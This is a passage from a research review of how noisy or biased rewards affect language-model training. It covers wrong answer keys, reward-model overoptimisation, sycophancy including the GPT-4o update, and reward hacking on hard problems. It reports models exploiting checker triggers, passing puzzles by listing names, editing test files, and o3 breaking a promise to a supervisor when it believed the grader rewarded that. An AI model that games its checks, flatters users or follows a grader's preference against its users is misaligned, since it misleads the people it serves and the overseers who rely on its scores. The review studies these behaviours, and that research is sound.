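The reward was higher because Shao and colleagues had chosen keys that the model already gave often as answers, so they were easy to match. A correct key that the model gave as often would presumably be just as easy to match. Zhu and Kang also say that the model became overconfident, but they did not compare its confidence with its accuracy. Low entropy shows only that it gave the same answers more consistently.

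The model also reasoned less. On AIME problems, the average response shrank from 1,343 tokens with correct keys to 932 with wrong ones.

Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, and none consistently improved on the original by more than 2 points. One of them, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. Removing the division fixed overconfidence about random outcomes, but it gives a model no way to detect a wrong answer key. Another variant corrects the reward for a known error rate, and it failed even when the researchers supplied the true rate.

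### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of training on mistakes that people had made. Each item in the BIRD dataset pairs a question in ordinary language with a database query that should answer it. Of 600 training items, they found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items.

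Training on the original items gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The comparison is useful in practice because both sets used the same questions and the errors were real. The test set was a corrected version of the benchmark, so lower scores reflect worse queries rather than disagreement with a faulty key.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned the annotators' habits. A test on new items with uncorrected human labels could. If the models trained on the original items did better there, they would have learned to predict the mistakes.

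### Active and inactive wrong keys

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues call a wrong answer key active if the model sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. An inactive key only wastes the question, because none of the model's answers earn a reward, but an active key rewards a particular wrong answer and makes it more likely.

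The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced answer keys with either text the model was unlikely to write (inactive noise) or wrong answers it had just given (active noise). The table shows the model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, with correction | Active | Active, with correction |
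|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

The model still gained 11 points when 90% of the keys were inactive, though only 80 problems could teach it anything, but it ended below its starting level when 90% were active. At noise rates between 30% and 70%, results for the two kinds of noise differed by less than 2 points. The results do not change smoothly with the noise rate, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

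Whether a key is active can also change during training. A wrong answer that the model never gives at first may become common later, and the key then begins to reinforce it.

### The early rise and online correction

Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the answer keys wrong and tracked its most common answer to each training problem. At first, the accuracy of these answers rose at a similar rate whether the key was right or wrong. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. Arpit and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers, which learned shared patterns before they memorised individual wrong labels.

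The explanation is that one set of parameters serves all the problems. Learning to solve a problem with a correct key also makes the right answer more likely on a similar problem with a wrong key. Yang and colleagues prove that the right answer gains ground early on if the share of wrong keys is below

γC / (γC + N),

where C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on problems with correct and wrong keys, and γ measures how much an update on the first kind helps with the second. If C and N are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

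The proof also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong key. This is not true of the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, where each wrong key had been the model's most common answer.

Their method, online label refinement, uses the early rise to repair the keys. After the first few passes through the data, it replaces a key with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

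- the share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising fast enough from one pass to the next;
- that answer is also the one that has most often been the most common in earlier passes.

In the run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. The method raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points with inactive noise and 3.9 with active noise. In a larger test with 4,000 problems and half the answer keys wrong, the gains were 5.6 and 3.6 points, respectively.

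The method can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the model's own majority answer becomes the new key. At 90% active noise, it only brought accuracy back to about the starting level. But the original keys still carry useful information, since training on the model's majority answers alone gave 36.9% accuracy, while the method reached 41.9% with half the keys wrong and active.

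A standard remedy in supervised learning is to keep the items with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are right. It did badly here because in GRPO a low loss often means that all the answers to a question earned the same reward, and the model learns nothing from those questions. With 50% active noise, the method reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%.

### Gaming or learning the wrong thing

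A model that solved every problem correctly would earn no reward on Zhu and Kang's set of wrong answer keys. The honest ceiling is therefore zero, and all the reward earned by the model in the experiment was above it. This looks like gaming if judged by the score alone.

However, the model probably did not learn to withhold correct answers. The keys came from problems on which its most common answer had been wrong, and training made it repeat those mistakes more reliably. It also got worse on benchmarks with correct keys, where repeating the mistakes brought no benefit. A model that had learned to exploit the key would more likely give wrong answers only where it predicted that the key was wrong.

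Some models seem to have memorised the answer keys instead. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model sometimes solved and replaced some of the keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science. A Llama model trained on mathematics got worse results once half the keys were wrong, yet its training reward rose about as fast as with correct keys. In the same study, models that quickly reached a high training reward often gave reasoning that did not support their final answers, as one would expect if they had memorised those answers.

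Gaming is clearer when the checker's mistakes depend on something the model can easily put in its answer. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and co-authors, who made a checker accept wrong answers that contained a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because genuine attempts at the problem passed more often.

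Lv and colleagues produced a milder case by rewarding 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", instead of checking answers. They also penalized repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% and then declined, because the model kept going back over its reasoning from new angles, sometimes after it had already found the right answer, until it ran out of space for a final answer. This earned the reward for phrases and avoided the repetition penalty.

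Models do not always learn to exploit natural errors in a checker. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrongly passed programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

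## Noisy human preferences, reward models and sycophancy

A wrong answer in a mathematics answer key can be replaced with the right one, but there isn't always a right answer when people choose between two chatbot replies. An annotator may have clicked the wrong button, two annotators may want different things, or nearly all annotators may favour a reply for a bad reason, such as that it flatters the user. A reward model learns from all these choices in the same way, but they affect gaming very differently.

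### From comparisons to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and change its output from text to a single number. If two responses to a prompt get scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one an annotator prefers. A gap of 1.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores to lower the log loss on annotators' choices.

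Suppose response A is clearly better than B, but annotators pick the wrong one by accident a quarter of the time. The best-fitting gap between their scores is then ln 3 ≈ 1.1. With enough comparisons, random slips shrink the gap but leave A ahead. They can still distort how much better one response looks than another. If B is also clearly better than C, and annotators slip at the same rate on every pair, the two gaps add up to 2.2. That predicts that annotators choose A over C 90% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

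### Slips, tastes and shared biases

Annotators often disagree. In the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang and co-authors reported that OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The same year, Bai and co-authors found that Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time with the crowdworkers who labelled hh-rlhf, the company's public preference dataset.

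We can't tell from these rates why people disagree. The table compares three imaginary datasets. In the first, every annotator picks the worse reply by accident 30% of the time. In the second, 70% of annotators always prefer short replies and 30% always prefer long ones. In the third, everyone picks whichever reply agrees with the user.

| Source of the choices | Two annotators agree | One annotator, asked twice, agrees | Best predictor matches |
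|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Different tastes | 58% | 100% | 70%, or 100% if it knows who is choosing |
| Shared bias | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Slips and differences in taste can produce the same rate of agreement between people, but a developer can tell them apart by showing each person the same pair of replies twice. A choice that reflects taste is right for the person who made it. A reward model trained without information about who is choosing will still learn the majority's taste, and training against it can leave the minority with replies they don't like.

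A bias that annotators share raises their agreement rate, so a high rate doesn't guarantee good labels. A preference for replies that are long, confidently worded or agree with the user is such a bias if it leads most annotators to choose worse replies. A model can predict the labeling mistakes and score above the honest ceiling by repeating them only in this third dataset.

### Over-optimisation with error-free labels

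Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised a language model's responses for the proxy score and tracked how the gold score changed.

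They tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score relative to its starting level followed these formulas:

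- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

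Random labelling errors did not cause the fall, because the response with the higher gold score always got the label "better". Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score could not have caused it either. In the earlier example with such noise, half of any extra score reflected true value. Gao and colleagues give the general share as Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which shrinks as noise increases but never becomes negative. A falling gold score requires another kind of error, such as the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied, or errors that grow as responses move away from the training data.

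Gao and colleagues think the second kind was mainly responsible. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may give a high score to an absurdly long one. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Collecting new comparisons as the responses change should reduce such errors. Their formula predicts that covering the same distance in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. They derived this prediction from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. New comparisons would not recover the part of the gain lost to independent noise.

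The design leaves out human bias, because the gold model defines what counts as good. If people had trained the gold model to score flattery highly, a flattering response would have counted as a real improvement.

### Random errors in the labels

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to test the effect of label noise. The researchers trained small proxy models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons. The labels either all agreed with a gold model trained on human preferences or were randomly flipped 25% of the time. The researchers ran each setting four times. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, so they could apply best-of-n sampling for a wide range of n.

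The gold score sometimes rose and then fell even with correct labels, but this pattern was more pronounced when 25% of the labels were flipped. That flip rate is a plausible rough stand-in for disagreement, since two annotators who independently make mistakes a quarter of the time agree on 62.5% of comparisons, close to Anthropic's figure. But flipping labels simulates only mistakes, and real disagreement also reflects tastes and biases.

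Training probably turns random errors in the labels into fixed errors in the reward model, which would reconcile the result with the argument that simple noise cannot make the gold score fall. A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so a search for high scores can keep finding the same mistake. These mistakes are probably largest for unusual responses, where there are few comparisons to average over, in which case the errors depend on the response.

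A shortage of data should have a similar effect. Randomly flipping 25% of preference labels halves every difference in win rate between kinds of response. Measuring a small difference equally well then takes about four times as many comparisons, so 80,000 noisy comparisons would be roughly as informative as 20,000 clean ones.

Khalaf and colleagues found reward hacking more apparent with less data, but this does not mean that more data always gave better responses. They define hacking as a gold score that rises and then falls, so a score that falls from the start does not count. They suggest that with more data the errors may show up sooner, causing the score to fall from the start. In some noisy runs, the gold score stayed flat or fell at first and improved only when n was large.

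A toy example from the same paper shows the usual shape of the curve. Proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a response with proxy score x has a true value proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that the best response has a value of 1. True value therefore rises with the proxy score up to about 0.92, then falls to zero at a score of 1.

| Responses sampled (n) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
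|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

This example has no noise. The proxy misranks responses only in the top 8%, but with 50 samples the winner comes from that range 98% of the time.

### Hedged sampling

Khalaf and colleagues propose selecting less aggressively, which they call hedging. In one version, soft best-of-n sampling, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy score. Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n sampling. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 and λ is 1, the method chooses them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time.

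Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which further optimisation stops improving the true score. In experiments with trained proxies, soft sampling with a well-chosen λ could match best-of-n sampling's highest gold score, and the score then stayed almost level as n grew. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking for only the top 5% of responses. Hedging raised the expected true score by 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n sampling, starting at about 50 samples.

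To tune λ, a developer needs true scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from a more expensive judge. Tuning helps against reward model errors that the judge doesn't share. If both the judge and the reward model favour flattery, HedgeTune will treat flattery as quality.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf to test whether annotators prefer responses that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used those descriptions to predict the annotators' choices. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed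 a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

They also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

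The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect the difficulty of spotting a well-written falsehood more than a wish to hear agreement. The error is still systematic, because a model can learn that raters prefer persuasive falsehoods on hard questions.

People who hold the opinion in question may be more biased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and were more willing to use them again.

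In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets: hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. For each pair of replies, an AI grader judged which was more agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
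| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Random slips would pull these differences towards zero, so slips cannot explain them. But some of the agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the differences were +14.5 points in hh-rlhf, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The clearest sign of bias was in Chatbot Arena, where the difference was +23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, compared with +3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

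These results are evidence against the simple explanation that annotators everywhere teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a less direct route, in which annotators prefer agreement when users are right and a reward model learns from this to reward agreement in general. They did not test this by training reward models on the data.

### How training amplifies a bias

Optimisation has had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses. When it chose from more responses, the chosen ones were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating mistakes became more common, and so did biased feedback on work that the user claimed to like or dislike. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward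 model cannot have been its only source.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification more directly, with an AI judge instead of human labels. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for social harmony, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO using each set of instructions.

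After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions emphasised the value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, when it had the same sign for all 20 values.

The instructions built a bias into the reward, so noise does not explain the gap. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The selection process also showed that, of the 50 values most closely tied to sycophancy, 76% led judges to favour overconfident claims.

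### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its forum).

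OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Random errors in individual ratings average out over many users, but a tendency to rate agreeable replies more highly does not. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes has this tendency, so its explanation points to bias rather than noise. The explanation remains tentative because OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

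The same bias probably affected the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and based its decision on the users' response. A trial that measures approval cannot detect that a model has learned to win approval in the wrong way, just as a validation set labelled by a weak teacher cannot detect that a student has copied the teacher's mistakes.

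OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect without training the models. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Does sycophancy destroy calibration?

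Training a model to agree with false claims might also make it worse at estimating how likely it is to be right. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

The test consisted of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.126) and 0.103 after the sycophancy training (0.082 to 0.135). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy also changed little, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

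After Sahoo recalibrated the models on held-out questions, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the original model and 0.037 for a control model trained on correct trivia answers. So "collapse" is the wrong word for these results, but they don't show that sycophancy leaves calibration intact. The training may have been too weak, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The study also used only one training run.

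A more basic problem is that the test questions contained no opinion from a user, so the model had nothing to agree with. Suppose a model repeats all 200 of the annotators' predictable mistakes in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, and always states 99% confidence. It is right 80% of the time and has an ECE of 0.19 when scored against the true answers, but it appears to be always right, with an ECE of 0.01, when scored against the annotators' labels. A stronger test would put wrong opinions in the prompts and compare the model's confidence with the true answers.

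Larger changes in calibration have appeared after training, but their causes are less clear. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Post-training included much besides rewards for agreement, so the comparison does not isolate sycophancy. Bereket and Leskovec found still larger errors, but these came from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, in training that involved no user to agree with.

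### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to please its grader against its users' wishes, as later versions of o3 did in tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and that users, for example, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

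The researchers repeated this for three coding styles and for several pairs of authorities, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The trend towards the grader appeared in the average over 14 coding tests. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a test of honesty. A coding agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

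| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was therefore far more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite.

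This experiment concerns bias, because the invented grader had a consistent preference that the model could learn. It suggests that later in training, a model may respond more strongly to a grader's known preference for agreement. However, Højmark and colleagues did not test sycophancy towards users, vary the noise in the reward, or set a target above the honest ceiling, and the trend comes from a single training run.

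Results from two other models provide some evidence that learning to cheat can make a model more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

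## Training experiments on problems beyond a model's reach

Findings about problems too hard for a model carry over only in part to noisy tasks. A model fails at hard problems because it lacks the ability, which training can improve, but training can't improve its predictions of a coin flip. Findings about how training treats failure may still carry over, because a pass-or-fail reward is zero whatever the reason for failing.

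### Problems that teach nothing

GRPO provides no training signal from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. To see how often this happens, Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. It never solved 147 of them, about 7%. They then trained it on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps, with eight attempts per problem. The share of the 147 it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from about 2% to 24% in the first 300 to 400 steps, then levelled off.

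A model that fails a problem 64 times may still be able to solve it. If it solves a problem 1.5% of the time, it has about a 38% chance of failing 64 times in a row. When the prompt included the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, Qwen3-1.7B solved 34% of the 147 problems within eight attempts, and with the whole solution it solved 85%.

As long as no wrong answer can pass, training on problems beyond a model's reach mainly wastes computation. Most of the evidence of harm comes from hard problems on which the model occasionally earns a reward.

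### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They called a problem unlearnable if the model got it right at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs, 26% improved in all three, and 24% earned no reward in at least one run. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 17%, 14% and 47%.

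Chen and colleagues sampled extra answers and reused old ones so that every group of eight contained exactly one correct attempt, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained, as it did with groups of 64. The unlearnable problems differed in that their correct attempts pushed the model's parameters in directions that had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on other problems did not transfer to them.

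GPT-5-mini also graded the reasoning behind their correct answers as worse. One problem asked for the volume of a region in which no coordinate may be negative. The model described a square with corners at negative coordinates, took an eighth of its area for no valid reason, and got the correct answer, 32. The checker assessed only the final answer, so this attempt received the same reward as a valid solution.

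Chen and colleagues call this unintentional reward hacking. It is closer to luck than a learned exploit, because the model's success rate on these problems stayed low. But with longer training, the reward on some of them jumped while scores on validation problems fell. Memorised answers would produce that pattern, though the experiment did not identify the cause.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B eight attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by whether all, some or none of the attempts were right. Training only on the problems with no correct attempt gave an average score of 30.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for training on the full set. Problems that the model solved some of the time were the most useful for training.

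The researchers also trained copies of the model on one problem each. Copies trained on a hard problem had the most varied results, and some ended up worse than before training. In one rewarded attempt at a geometry problem, the model wrote "40" with no working.

To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Training on hard problems often weakened features associated with reasoning. It strengthened features for filler, such as connecting phrases and forms of "to be", and for surface details, such as the letters that name points in a diagram. These changes accompanied the lower scores, but the analysis does not show that they caused them.

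Some of the harmful problems seemed beyond the model only because their answer keys were faulty. One problem was to find the total cost of a man's pills over 14 days. The model correctly answered $574, but the key gave $41, the cost for one day. Another was to find how many rabbits and weasels were left, and the model gave both numbers where the key had their sum. Selecting problems by low success rate therefore also selects for faulty keys, so the model is trained on label errors as well as on problems it can't solve.

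### Forgetting easier problems

Training on hard problems can do harm even without bad reasoning or incorrect answer keys. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either easy or hard mathematics problems, leaving out those that remained unsolved after training. They then measured how many test problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

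| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

After 512 steps, training on hard problems had best preserved the model's range. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this training to 2,048 steps, the model increasingly failed on easier problems it used to solve, and its overall score fell, but it also solved more of the problems the original model could not solve. This is a trade-off between two kinds of legitimate problem-solving, so a falling score after long training on hard problems is not by itself a sign of gaming.

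### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with an exploit that worked on every problem, which none of those experiments had. Each puzzle describes some trains, including details such as the colour of their cars, and states which go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

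Many differently worded rules can be correct, so an automatic checker usually tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east." Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1."

Helff and colleagues detect answers that only list names by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their properties the same, and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming but a list of names fails, so they count an answer as a shortcut if it passes before the renaming and fails after it.

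One study tested language models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all the models, it found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 331 of the 458, while the other models' shortcuts rose from a handful to 127.

These counts suggest a stronger effect of difficulty than the data support, because a model doesn't need a shortcut on a puzzle it can solve. The last column below divides the number of shortcuts by the number of puzzles for which the model found no valid rule. Each row covers 250 puzzles.

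| Model | Levels | Solved with a valid rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts per unsolved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 6–10 | 74% | 37 | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11–15 | 12% | 147 | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16–20 | 3% | 184 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 11–15 | 74% | 23 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 16–20 | 44% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 11–15 | 50% | 14 | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 16–20 | 23% | 18 | 9% |

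GPT-5 nano took five times as many shortcuts at levels 16–20 as at levels 6–10, but its rate of shortcuts per unsolved puzzle rose only from 57% to 76%. For GPT-5 mini at medium effort, that rate did not rise. Most of the increase in shortcuts therefore comes from the models failing more often, and a smaller part comes from them cheating more often after they fail.

Failure alone did not produce shortcuts. GPT-4o solved only 1% to 2% of the puzzles in the ten harder levels but never used a shortcut. Neither did any other model that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Among the models trained with RLVR, Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, produced 13. GPT-5 mini went from none at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. A model that thinks longer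 has more opportunity to find a shortcut as well as the rule.

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, using the ordinary checker to reward one copy and the checker that renames the trains to reward the other. They scored both copies with both checkers throughout training.

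With the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The puzzles and the amount of training were the same, so the weaker checker caused the shortcuts, at least in this pair of runs. The experiment did not vary puzzle difficulty, so it can't show whether harder puzzles would have led to shortcuts sooner.

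### Training at the edge of ability

The LessWrong post *We need to RL less* (2026) argues that task difficulty is a main cause of reward hacking in current models. It cites evidence that models gain most from tasks at the edge of their ability, which they usually fail in one attempt but pass within 64, and that AI companies try to buy such tasks. It argues that a model that needs all its ability to succeed has none left for anything the grader does not reward, such as following the intent of the task. The post also draws on findings about "desperate" internal activity in models facing apparently impossible tasks. It proposes training on tasks that a model passes about once in four attempts.

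GRPO's formula gives some reason to expect a difference between an honest success rate of one in 64 attempts (about 1.5%) and one in four (25%). At 1.5%, an exploit will usually be the only pass in its group of eight attempts and get the full advantage of +2.65. At 25%, about two of the other seven attempts will pass honestly, so the exploit's advantage falls to about +1.3, and each honest solution gets the same advantage.

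Training on problems beyond a model's reach can teach it to cheat only if an exploit exists and the model finds it. Otherwise, a harder task produces more zero scores, as in Zhu and Han's experiment. With the renaming checker, the Olmo model likewise had no shortcut to learn. The post accepts part of this point, and also recommends catching exploits during training, closing loopholes and ensuring that tasks have honest solutions. A harder task can also make cheating more difficult. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower hacking rates on the harder of two programming benchmarks and attributes this to the hack being harder to carry out there. However, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that finished models mostly cheated more as games got harder.

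Commenters on the post doubted that anyone would accept the loss of capability. One described a model that, when asked about an obscure video game mechanic, found the answer in the game's decompiled source code. The experimental evidence on this loss is mixed. Training on easy problems narrowed the range of problems that Nguyen and colleagues' model could solve. But in the study that sorted problems using eight attempts at each, training without the hardest ones gave better results than training on the full set.

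Another commenter pointed out that easier tasks could be worthwhile even if each one teaches less. If a hard task adds ten times as much capability as an easy one but a hundred times as much misalignment, a company could use ten times as many easy tasks and get the same capability with a tenth of the misalignment. These numbers are invented. The commenter asked whether anyone had compared training at success rates of about 25% and 1.5%, and nobody in the discussion cited such a study.

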